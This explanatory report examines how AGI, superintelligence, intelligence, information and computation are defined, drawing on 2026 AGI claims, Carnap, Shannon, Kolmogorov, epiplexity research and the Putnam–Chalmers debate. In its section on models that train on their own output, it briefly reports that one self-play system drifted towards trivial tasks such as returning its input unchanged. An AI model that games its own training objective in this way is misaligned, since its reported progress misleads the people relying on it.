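# Defining intelligence, knowledge and information processing in debates about general intelligence and superintelligence

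## What counts as a precise definition, and why these terms lack one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. Superintelligence means an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain. Both terms depend on the older word "intelligence", and most accounts of intelligence depend on "knowledge" and "information". Researchers have given some of these words exact technical meanings, especially "information", but none of the five has a single definition that everyone who uses it accepts. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, made the same observation about AGI after a dispute in March 2026 over whether it already existed.

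The dispute returned on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted the remark alongside the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* gives 6 September as the date when the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia posted on X that AGI had arrived with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips.

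The AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, replied on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which said that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Society compared Astra's published results, including its scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, and concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It did not count a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow as part of Astra's record, because a stronger internal OpenAI model had produced it. Several systems may together have a range of abilities that no single one of them has, so anyone who claims that AGI has arrived has to say which system they mean.

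In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman acknowledged that people "have their own definition of AGI" and called it "this blurry thing". He expected that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Taken literally, this is a forecast about opinion, because it comes true when enough people agree to use the term, whatever their reasons. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) argue in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* that without an agreed definition, no one can test whether a system is intelligent. The same holds for AGI, since nobody can say which observation would count against the claim that a system has reached it.

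### Four kinds of definition

People can mean several things when they ask for a definition, and arguments about AGI often go wrong because one side supplies something the other didn't ask for.

A report of usage describes how speakers use a word, and it is true or false of those speakers. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* gives such a report. During the lean years of AI research in the 1990s, "AGI" was the term used by a small community that still wanted to build thinking machines. Its members expected machines to pass the human level eventually and used a separate term, artificial superintelligence, for what would come after. Lately the two ideas have merged. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now use "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Such a report can be accurate and still settle nothing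 about Astra, because the usage it describes is divided.

A stipulative definition sets what a word means within a conversation, contract or paper. It can be more or less useful, but not true or false. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* contains an example from March 2026. Fridman offered what he called a perhaps "ridiculous definition" of AGI: an AI system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He asked how far away that was. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." Huang relied on the exact wording: Fridman had said a billion and had not said the company must last forever, so an agent would qualify if it built a small app, sold it to a few billion people for fifty cents and then went out of business. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

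Speakers may also drop the definitions they stipulate. When Huang announced AGI again in a September post, he did not mention the billion-dollar company, as Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Eleven days earlier, he had told investors in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that "for many tasks" AGI had already been achieved and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". AGI "for many tasks" is an odd phrase, since "general" was meant to exclude systems that qualify on only some tasks. Within six months, Huang had used the term in at least two senses and had also dismissed it.

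An operational definition states which test or measurement decides whether a word applies. The best-known example in this field comes from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine thinking, which Brockman described as an operational definition in the Stratechery interview. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The procedure is clear enough that two people who disagree about everything else can run it and get the same result. But an exact test can still measure the wrong thing. Sritriratanarak and Garcia share Turing's wish to judge a system by its inputs and outputs alone, but they think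 he wrongly assumed that great skill at conversation implies intelligence. They reply to the charge of moving the goalposts by saying that the original test left out important aspects from the start.

Explication replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one built for a stated purpose. The term comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who used the word "fish" as one of his examples. In older everyday speech, any animal that lived in the sea could be a fish, including whales. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept that excludes whales. The new concept is more useful because many more generalizations hold for all fish in the new sense than for everything the old word covered. An explication changes the existing concept rather than reporting how people use it, but it is also more than a stipulation, because the new concept must still be usable in most cases where the old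 one was.

### Carnap's criteria, and what Wang made of them

It is not possible to verify a definition by experiment or proof, as Sritriratanarak and Garcia concede of their own. An explication can nevertheless be better or worse, and Carnap in 1950 gave four requirements for judging one. The AI researcher Pei Wang quotes them in full in *Working Definition*, a chapter of his online book on intelligence:

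- Similarity. In most cases where people have used the old concept, they can use the new one. Considerable differences are allowed.
- Exactness. Explicit rules govern the use of the new concept and connect it to a system of other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness. The new concept helps in stating many general truths: empirical laws for an empirical concept, theorems for a logical one.
- Simplicity. The new concept is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

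Carnap ranked simplicity last but did not say how to weigh the other requirements against each other when they conflict. According to Wang, they conflict because an exact and simple definition of an ordinary word usually departs from the way people use it, while a theory that keeps to everyday use inherits too much uncertainty to be fruitful. He advises against pressing any one requirement too hard.

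Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applied the scheme to his own field, adapting two of the criteria. He took exactness to mean drawing a sharp boundary, and fruitfulness to mean leading to fruitful research, since a definition of AI specifies what researchers should build and so influences the path they take. He then assessed the field's representative definitions, which he sorted by how a machine is supposed to resemble a human mind: in brain structure, outward behaviour, the capability to solve hard problems, particular cognitive functions such as reasoning and perception, or a general principle underlying all of these. Each choice implies a different measure. Someone who defines intelligence by brain structure would measure how closely a model matches the brain, while someone who defines it by capability would count solved problems, so the same machine can improve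 on one measure while getting worse on another. In the technical-report version of the paper, Wang calls the existing working definitions "not equivalent and even incompatible", though he grants that each has some theoretical and practical value.

Defining intelligence by resemblance to the brain is fairly exact, but it excludes any machine that solves problems by other means. This departs from ordinary usage and would rule out a general theory of intelligence from the start. Defining it by problem-solving capability is closer to ordinary usage but does a poor job of separating intelligent programs from others, because every useful program solves some problem. Wang's own proposal, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, is a definition by principle.

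*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, objects to Wang's definition on grounds of similarity. It suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, so that the definition comes closer to the way people talk about animals and human experts. Chen (2026) assessed six definitions against Carnap's four requirements. The six included IQ testing, reward optimisation, learning efficiency and adaptation to an environment. Chen found existing definitions too centred on humans to support empirical comparison with machines, and set out to supply a universal one. Carnap's criteria do not settle which definition is best, but they require anyone who proposes one to state what it gives up in similarity and show what it gains in return.

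### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Defining terms would settle some disagreements about AGI but not others. William James gave a classic example of the first kind in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means facing its front, then its side, then its back. Two people who disagree about whether he goes round it can agree on where the man and the squirrel are at every moment, so their dispute is only about what "go round" means.

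The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a procedure in his 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*. The two sides stop using the disputed word and its close synonyms, then restate their positions in the remaining vocabulary. If they still disagree about a statement that was part of the original dispute, they disagree about something other than the word. Otherwise, the dispute was verbal.

Musser reports a disagreement on which to try this. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived with large language models, several years before Astra, because those models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who used the term early on, thinks that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power on a simple query. It would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason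 better. Without the words "AGI", "general" and "intelligent", Agüera y Arcas is saying that language models perform an open-ended range of tasks, and Bach is saying that they need enormous amounts of text and computation to do it. Both statements can be true, and neither man has any obvious reason to deny the other's. Their disagreement over whether AGI has arrived was therefore largely about the word. But Agüera y Arcas also claims that a system which masters language thereby gains access to ever broader abilities. This can be stated without the banned words, and evidence could bear on it because it is a claim about machines.

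Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same pattern among better-known verdicts. Researchers who examined GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, judged it an early and incomplete AGI. Geoffrey Hinton thinks today's language models are intelligent and understand things. Yann LeCun rates current systems below a house cat, and other critics see no intelligence in what they regard as oversized models tuned to benchmarks. Nguyen argues that the GPT-4 researchers were judging performance, Hinton behaviour, LeCun reasoning and the other critics efficiency, and that a separate word for each would make the debate more precise. This seems right, but part of the disagreement is factual. Even with a separate word for reasoning, researchers would still have to investigate whether current systems can plan.

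The procedure has a limit, because people sometimes agree on the facts and keep arguing when the word itself has consequences. According to the interviewer in the Stratechery conversation, the definition of AGI used to matter to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Roytburg reports that the critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Two parties to a contract may agree on everything a system can do and still dispute which meaning should govern.

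### Essentially contested concepts

W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that disputes of this kind have no natural end for certain words. He called them essentially contested concepts and included art and democracy among his examples. People use such a word to praise an achievement that has several parts. Reasonable people rank those parts differently, and new circumstances can change what the word covers in unpredictable ways. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word and defends that use against them. Gallie added two conditions to distinguish these concepts from merely confused ones. All sides must trace their use to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop what was good in it.

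"Intelligence" fits much of this description. The word is a term of praise, and Huang objected to that when he told Fridman that society has elevated it too far and that intelligence is merely "a functional thing". People also rank its parts differently. Nguyen lists learning, adaptability, planning, knowledge, reasoning and efficiency, among others, and cites a collection of about seventy definitions. The meaning is also open to revision. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal for a 1956 workshop, and the proposal did not define the term. Each later research programme chose its own capabilities to work on, and what counted as intelligence changed as machines succeeded at tasks that had seemed to require it.

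Gallie's account fits intelligence least well in requiring a shared exemplar. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but several of the people who define intelligence do not accept it as a standard. Sritriratanarak and Garcia borrow the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's comparison that a biologist's definition of swimming is of little use for studying how submarines move. Chen objects to human-centred definitions for a related reason. If the parties do not share an exemplar, some of them may be talking about different things, and using different names would then help more than further argument. Gallie's account therefore suggests that no single definition is likely to capture the everyday word to general satisfaction, but that does not prevent anyone from building an exact concept for a stated purpose.

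### The everyday senses, and a test for definitions

Information and knowledge have loose everyday meanings. Information is whatever someone can gather about something from a message, a record or a signal, and people often assume it is true. A person has knowledge when they have got something right and can rely on it, and the word also covers skills, such as knowing how to swim. Sritriratanarak and Garcia define knowledge simply as information about the world, so most of its meaning depends on how information is defined.

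Intelligence, in ordinary use, is being good at understanding, learning and working things out, and people mostly attribute it by comparing one person or animal with another. AGI suggests a machine that can do roughly any mental task a person can. Superintelligence suggests one that would do better than the most able people at nearly all of those tasks. These descriptions leave open how much ability is enough and who the "people" are.

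The rest of this report asks what each proposed definition counts, what it leaves open, and whether it gives the right answer on clear cases. A clear case is one that rivals agree on before the argument starts. For example, a definition of general intelligence fails if it includes Musser's pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, and a definition of human-level general intelligence fails if it excludes ordinary healthy adults. Astra is not a clear case, so using it to test a definition would assume the answer. A definition that gets a clear case wrong can still be acceptable, as the whale example shows, but only if what it makes possible elsewhere justifies the exception.

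These questions can be applied to Fridman's definition, which is based on a billion-dollar company. It requires founding, growing and running a technology business until it reaches that value. It leaves open how long the value must last, how much of the success may be luck, and how many of the staff may be human, since Fridman allowed a team of "some agents, some humans". It also misclassifies clear cases, because almost every competent adult would fail it, while an agent that made one lucky app would pass.

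## Information: surprise, shortest description and learnable structure

"Information" is the most exactly defined term in this dispute. Claude Shannon published one definition in 1948, and Andrey Kolmogorov and others developed a second in the 1960s. Both assign more information to a page of random letters than to a page from a physics textbook, although most people would say the textbook page holds more. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure of learnable structure that should be higher for the textbook page.

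Under Shannon's definition, it is a theorem that processing data never adds information. People often argue from this that an AI system trained on human text, or on text it wrote itself, cannot gain anything new. The choice of definition matters because that conclusion relies on a different sense of "information".

### Shannon entropy and mutual information

Shannon's measure applies to a probability distribution. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a certain outcome carries 0 bits and an outcome with a chance of one in eight carries 3. Shannon entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes:

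H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, and the coin's entropy is the average over many flips, about 0.47 bits. Entropy is the lower limit on the average number of bits needed to send each outcome, so a long record of the biased coin's flips can be compressed to slightly less than half its length.

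Mutual information is the number of bits that learning one variable tells you, on average, about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X once Y is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a clerk writes down the result, making a mistake one time in ten. Before reading the note, you have 1 bit of uncertainty about the toss. Afterwards you have 0.47 bits, the same as for a biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The note gives you the difference, 0.53 bits, about the toss. Some theories of knowledge start from this reduction in uncertainty.

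### Kolmogorov complexity

If an outcome is certain to be the text of *Hamlet*, its Shannon entropy is zero, so entropy doesn't measure how much information the text itself contains. Kolmogorov complexity applies to single objects and is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object and then halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string.

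The length of the shortest description depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, and the translator is the same length for every program. This hardly matters for a large file, but it can decide the result for a short string, since a language could include a one-symbol command that prints that string. The constant comes up again in definitions of intelligence that use complexity to weight environments.

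No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would output a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. Any file compressor gives an upper limit on a string's complexity, but in general people cannot show that no shorter program exists.

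### What both measures miss

For data of a given length, random noise scores highest on both measures. They are useful to an engineer working out how much a channel must carry, but they are a poor guide to how much there is to learn from the data, because memorising a million tosses of a fair coin doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

Computer scientists have tried to separate structure from noise within Kolmogorov's framework. Moshe Koppel's "sophistication", from 1988, is roughly the length of the shortest description of a set in which the string is a typical member. A sequence of coin tosses has low sophistication because "all strings of this length" is an easy set to describe. But as Finzi and colleagues point out, nobody can prove that a particular string has high sophistication. A theorem of Gregory Chaitin's rules out proofs that any specific string has a complexity above a certain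 limit, often no more than a few thousand bits.

Both measures also allow the observer unlimited computing time. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives the example of all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A very short program can describe them by listing every possible text and keeping those that pass. The collection therefore has almost no structure by the classical measure, although mathematicians have spent centuries studying a small part of it.

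### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that a bounded observer can learn from data. A bounded observer is one with limited computing time. Time-bounded entropy is the part of the data that still looks random to that observer. The definition has four steps:

1. Fix a time limit T. Consider only programs that, within T steps, can give the probability of any possible data and can also draw samples with those probabilities.
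2. For each program P, add its length in bits, |P|, to the average number of bits it takes to encode the data X using its probabilities, which is the average of log₂(1/P(X)).
3. Choose the program with the smallest total. If two programs tie, choose the shorter.
4. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, S_T(X). The average number of bits it takes to encode the data with that program is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X).

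The second and third steps come from minimum description length, an older statistical principle for choosing the model that gives the shortest total description of a data set. Finzi and colleagues instead use it to compare data sets for a given amount of computing.

The measures can differ widely for the output of a cryptographic generator, a short program that stretches a random seed of, say, 128 bits into a string of a million bits. The generator is secure if no efficient test can distinguish its output from coin tosses. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits, because there are 2¹²⁸ possible seeds and each gives one output. Its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 128 bits plus the length of the generator program. But an observer who doesn't have the seed, or the time to try 2¹²⁸ possibilities, can predict the bits hardly better than by guessing.

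Finzi and colleagues proved a precise version of this. If no efficient test can tell n output bits from random ones with an advantage greater than ε, then the time-bounded entropy of those bits is more than n − 2 − nε bits, and their epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. If ε is one in a trillion, the million bits contain more than 999,997 bits of time-bounded entropy. Their epiplexity is about the length of a program that treats all strings as equally likely.

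| Source of a million bits | Shannon entropy | Kolmogorov complexity | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a fair coin | 1,000,000 | Almost always about 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | A very short program |
| Secure generator with a random 128-bit seed | At most 128 | At most 128 plus the generator | Nearly 1,000,000 | A very short program |
| Alternating 0s and 1s, starting at random | 1 | A very short program | About 1 | A very short program |

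The theorem concerns seeds of growing length and observers whose computing time grows only polynomially with that length, so the figures for a 128-bit seed illustrate the result rather than follow from it. The theorem also assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Since nobody can search through every program, Finzi and colleagues restricted the search to neural networks and estimated how many bits of structure a network absorbs during training. A network's loss on a piece of data is its surprise, which they measure in bits. For each new piece zᵢ, they take the loss just before the network trains on it, subtract the finished network's loss on the same piece, and add up the differences:

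S_T(X) ≈ Σ [log₂(1/Pᵢ(zᵢ)) − log₂(1/P_M(zᵢ))]

Pᵢ is the network after training on i pieces of data, and P_M is the fully trained network. The sum is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. This area is close to zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for a simple pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large only if the loss keeps falling substantially for a long time.

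Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their loss-curve estimate is not rigorous. It is the difference between two upper limits, which need not itself be an upper limit, and the program whose length it estimates might run too slowly to qualify. They also used a stricter method called requential coding, in which a student network generates candidate training data and a teacher network selects what the student trains on. A record of the teacher's selections is enough to reconstruct the student, and it takes few bits when the two networks nearly agree. Requential coding is two to ten times slower. The loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank data sets similarly.

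In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) used the stricter method to show that language models compress to about one bit per parameter when their size and training data are chosen to make the best use of the available computing. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones compressed to much smaller sizes, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

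### Three apparent paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues argue that three ideas about information are misleading when the observer's computing time is limited. Two come from classical theory: that deterministic processing cannot increase information, and that the order of data does not affect how much information they contain. The third, which many researchers assume, is that a model fitted to data can at best match the process that produced them.

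To test the first, they used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells updated step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They learned rule 15 almost immediately, so its data contained little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was all time-bounded entropy. On rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs were nearly the same length and ran for the same time, but they produced data with very different amounts to learn. The proof about generators shows that computation can create randomness for a bounded observer. The evidence that it can create large amounts of structure is mostly experimental, because the strongest existence theorem in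 the paper guarantees only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length.

The order of the data affected what networks learned from chess games. One group of networks read the moves followed by the final board, and another read the final board first. The board is easy to work out from the moves, but the moves are hard to recover from the board. Training with the board first gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, the board-first networks matched the others at chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

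For the third idea, Finzi and colleagues hid up to five cells of a 32-cell row and had a network predict the row four steps later under rule 30. The program that made the data only had to apply the rule and delete some cells, but the network had to work out which hidden values fitted the visible data. The computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and epiplexity rose as more cells were hidden. They compare this with Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the name must infer it from the clues. Training on human text may therefore require abilities that its writers did not use.

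More computing does not always reveal more structure. When networks had to predict the state of the cellular automaton rule 54 after 64 steps, epiplexity at first rose with the computing budget. Past a certain budget, it dropped abruptly. Networks that wrote out the intermediate rows then did better, probably because they had simply learned to apply the rule repeatedly.

Epiplexity also gives sensible results on natural data. Finzi and colleagues compared five billion tokens (units such as characters or pixels) each of web text, chess games and small images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99 per cent of it was random detail. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess.

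### Can anything new come from old data?

The theorem behind the "nothing new" argument is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on W only through X, then

I(W;Z) ≤ I(W;X)

If a second clerk copies the first clerk's note about the coin toss and also makes one mistake in ten, the copy agrees with the toss 82 per cent of the time. The first note carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss, and the copy carries 0.32. No method of copying could produce a note with more information about the toss than the first one.

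To apply this to AI, let W be the state of the world, X a collection of human text and Z a model trained on that text alone. The model cannot contain more information about the world than the text does. If the text contains no information about how many coins somebody buried in a field in 1350, no amount of training will reveal the number.

The same reasoning covers a model that trains on its own output. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) considers a loop in which each version of a model learns only from text generated by the previous version. The model's information about an outside target cannot systematically rise, and sampling and approximation errors usually make it fall. This limit holds only if the loop receives no fresh human data, no feedback from an environment and no verdicts from a fixed checker independent of the model. *When Updating Stops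 Being Learning* (2026) also concludes that a closed loop cannot add information.

The inequality still allows such a model to learn something new. Human text as a whole contains more than any one person knows, so a model limited to what the text contains could know more than any individual. The inequality also does not prevent a model from drawing conclusions that follow from the data but that nobody has drawn. For example, the product of two large primes determines the primes, so their Shannon entropy, given the product, is zero. By that measure, someone who finds them after a year of computing has learned nothing, even if they can now read messages they could not read the day before.

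In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) defend a more careful version of the pessimistic argument. They accept that conservation of information "sets a ceiling" without determining which methods work below it, and they distinguish the total information in data from the part a learner with limited resources can extract. They object that a model that learns only to reproduce its own output has no direction in which to improve. If the same model proposes a change and judges it, a rising score may only show that its proposals match its own judgments more often. Experiments, proof checkers and engineering tests can provide an independent standard, with or without a human present.

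AlphaZero is the best-known counterexample to the idea that Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures capture everything a system can learn. DeepMind's program reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes and the training procedure is a short program, yet the finished network has tens of millions of parameters. By Shannon's measure, there was nothing to find out, because the rules already determine the best moves. By Kolmogorov's, the network contains little information, because the rules, the training program and its random seed are enough to reproduce it.

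Finzi and colleagues answer that the computation itself produced the structure. A short program called minimax would play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. An observer with less time has to learn about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. This convincingly explains how a few rules can produce so much to learn. It is less clear how much AlphaZero learned, because Finzi and colleagues don't estimate its epiplexity, and its parameter count is a poor substitute.

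AlphaZero is consistent with the argument of Zenil and colleagues, because the rules of chess determined who won each game, regardless of the network's predictions. A language model can have a similar check when it works on mathematics or programming, but not when it writes about medieval coin hoards, unless someone excavates a site to test its claims.

Language models that train on their own output have had mixed results. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, examined models that set their own problems, solve them and check the answers. These models often stop improving within a few rounds because the new problems contain no more learnable information than the old ones. One earlier system drifted towards trivial tasks such as returning its input unchanged. Liu and colleagues recommend increasing the model's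 capacity as it learns and having it seek outside material.

But a model can sometimes improve without a checker. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, trained base language models on text the models had generated without a prompt. A model's own text helped it more than text from stronger models with different training, which suggests that the method amplifies abilities the model already has. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because a model can make better use of the information it contains without gaining information about the world.

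### Objections to epiplexity, and later tests

Epiplexity measures how much structure data has, not how useful that structure is. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular task. They still expect models trained on data with more structure to adapt better to unfamiliar tasks. If this were generally true, the measure would be fruitful in Carnap's sense.

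In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested the idea, which they called "largely untested". They trained a small language model on each of five kinds of text and found that estimated epiplexity correlated strongly with average accuracy on other tasks (r = 0.88, p = 0.05), though with five data points this is suggestive at best. They then used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose training data. A model with 1.3 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 43.3 per cent this way, compared with 42.8 using the best existing method and 42.2 with no selection.

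They also trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on text from a copy of itself that they had rewarded for raising epiplexity. GPT-2 became worse at predicting real text, but after fine-tuning on seven language tasks it averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original model. Most of the gain came from one task on which the original model's score varied widely between runs. Training on text from an unmodified copy of GPT-2 also raised the average, to 76.0. The procedure made essentially no difference when the model started from random weights. The benefit therefore seems to depend on what GPT-2 had already learned from human text, and only a small part of it, if any, is due to epiplexity.

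*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) raises a different objection, describing epiplexity as a "static, in-principle quantity" that leaves out what it takes to acquire the structure. The formal definition uses the best program that runs within the time limit, however hard that program would be to find. If the generator's 128-bit seed is fixed in advance instead of random, the best program contains the seed and reproduces all million bits, so the time-bounded entropy falls to almost nothing. No realistic learner could discover that program from the output. Estimates from training runs avoid this difficulty, but they measure what a particular kind of network learns, which may be less than the definition allows.

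The figure also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that a risk model can learn a great deal from a market simulator's data, but the data's epiplexity can collapse once the learner receives the simulator's code. A claim about how much can be learned from a data set is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the learner's computing budget and what the learner starts with.

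## Information processing: what makes a physical process a computation

Information processing is a physical process whose states stand for something and whose steps transform those states according to a rule. A pocket calculator processes information when someone enters 7 × 8 and it displays 56. People often describe both minds and computers as information processors, but this description is informative only if some physical processes are not information processing.

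Part of the difficulty is the word "information". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that any difference between two distinguishable physical states carries information in the thermodynamic sense, so in that sense everything that changes processes information. A harder problem is deciding when a physical object is running a program, which is an abstract list of states and transitions. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that under one natural criterion, a rock or a wall can run any program.

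### The triviality argument

Putnam's version, from 1988, concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for what follows each state. One very simple automaton alternates between state A and state B. Putnam argued that a rock runs this automaton from 12:00 to 12:07. His argument has five steps:

1. An object runs an automaton if some mapping pairs the object's physical states with the automaton's states so that the changes in one match the changes in the other.
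2. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it.
3. Any group of physical states, however miscellaneous, may count as a single state in the mapping.
4. Group together all the rock's states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes and pair them with A. Pair the rest with B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does.
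5. Nothing here depends on the choice of rock or automaton, so every ordinary object runs every automaton of this kind.

Putnam argued that if running the right program were enough to have a mind, a rock would have one, and concluded that computation cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind. Searle argued that under a suitable interpretation his wall runs the word processor WordStar, so whether something computes depends on how an observer interprets it.

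The automata in Putnam's argument receive no inputs. For automata that do receive them, he claimed only that any object with the right inputs and outputs runs every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. Even this weaker claim would erase the important distinction between programs that produce the same outputs in different ways. One program might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another spends an hour checking whether the number is prime and then prints 0 regardless. On Putnam's view, anything that runs one of these programs also runs the other.

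### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, rejects the first step. A program specifies what would happen in every state, including states that never occur, whereas Putnam's mapping describes only what the rock did on one occasion. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state in neither group. And if the automaton also had a rule that C leads to D, nothing in the rock would correspond to it.

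Chalmers found that this requirement was still too easy to meet. An object meets it for every automaton without inputs if the object contains a clock, which steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The other dial settings supply the states that the actual run missed. Adding inputs makes the requirement stricter, but an object can still meet it by also keeping a record of every input. With a dial and such a record, the machine that always prints 0 would count as running the prime-checking program.

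He solved this by requiring structure inside each state. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of separate values, and a rule specifies how each value depends on the others and on the input. A physical system runs the automaton only if it has a distinct region for each value and if every combination of values, including those that never occur, would lead to the right next state. A computer playing chess passes this test. If an engineer changed only the memory cells that record the white queen's position, the program would consider different moves. Searle's wall almost certainly has no set of regions that would respond to changes as WordStar's variables do.

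This account still counts many systems as computing. Every object runs some trivial automata, such as one with a single state, so a rock computes in the same sense as a laptop, though it computes very little. Chalmers accepts this because it doesn't mean that the rock runs every program. His definition also admits some false implementations, in which every part records the previous states of all the parts. Such a system with three parts triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. Chalmers thinks a better definition would exclude these systems, but they grow too fast to matter in practice.

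Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied that over a limited period every open system still goes through the same sequence of states as a program on a particular run. This is a serious point about consciousness, since it is hard to see how events that never happened could affect what someone experiences. It is weaker against claims about intelligence, because an ability includes what a system would do in other circumstances.

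### The mechanistic account

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini would deny that the rock computes. On his mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the parts of a digestive system do. The system's function is to manipulate "vehicles", such as voltages or the positions of beads, by a rule that responds to differences between parts of those vehicles. It must be possible to implement the same rule in other materials, for example with gears instead of transistors. Planets don't compute their orbits, because they have no function. A stomach has a function, but it doesn't compute either, because digestion depends on particular chemicals.

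This account has the advantage of making sense of errors. If a faulty calculator shows 54 for 7 × 8, Piccinini can say that it failed to multiply, whereas on a purely causal account it correctly computed some other function.

But the mechanistic account may also count too many things as computing. In a comment on Piccinini's *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Eric Thomson suggested that simple enzymes, or organisms that move towards light, might satisfy the definition. Maley (2023) makes a more damaging objection in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*. He argues that the requirement that a computation not depend on its material can be read in two ways, one of which lets in too many things, while the other excludes the brain's supposed computations, even though explaining them is a large part of the theory's purpose. The account also needs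 a way of assigning functions that doesn't depend on the observer's choice, or Searle's problem returns.

Piccinini (2018) argues in *Physical Computation* that everything that processes information computes, but that a system can compute without processing information. A chip that sorts meaningless strings of letters would be an example.

### Six processes in a chess program

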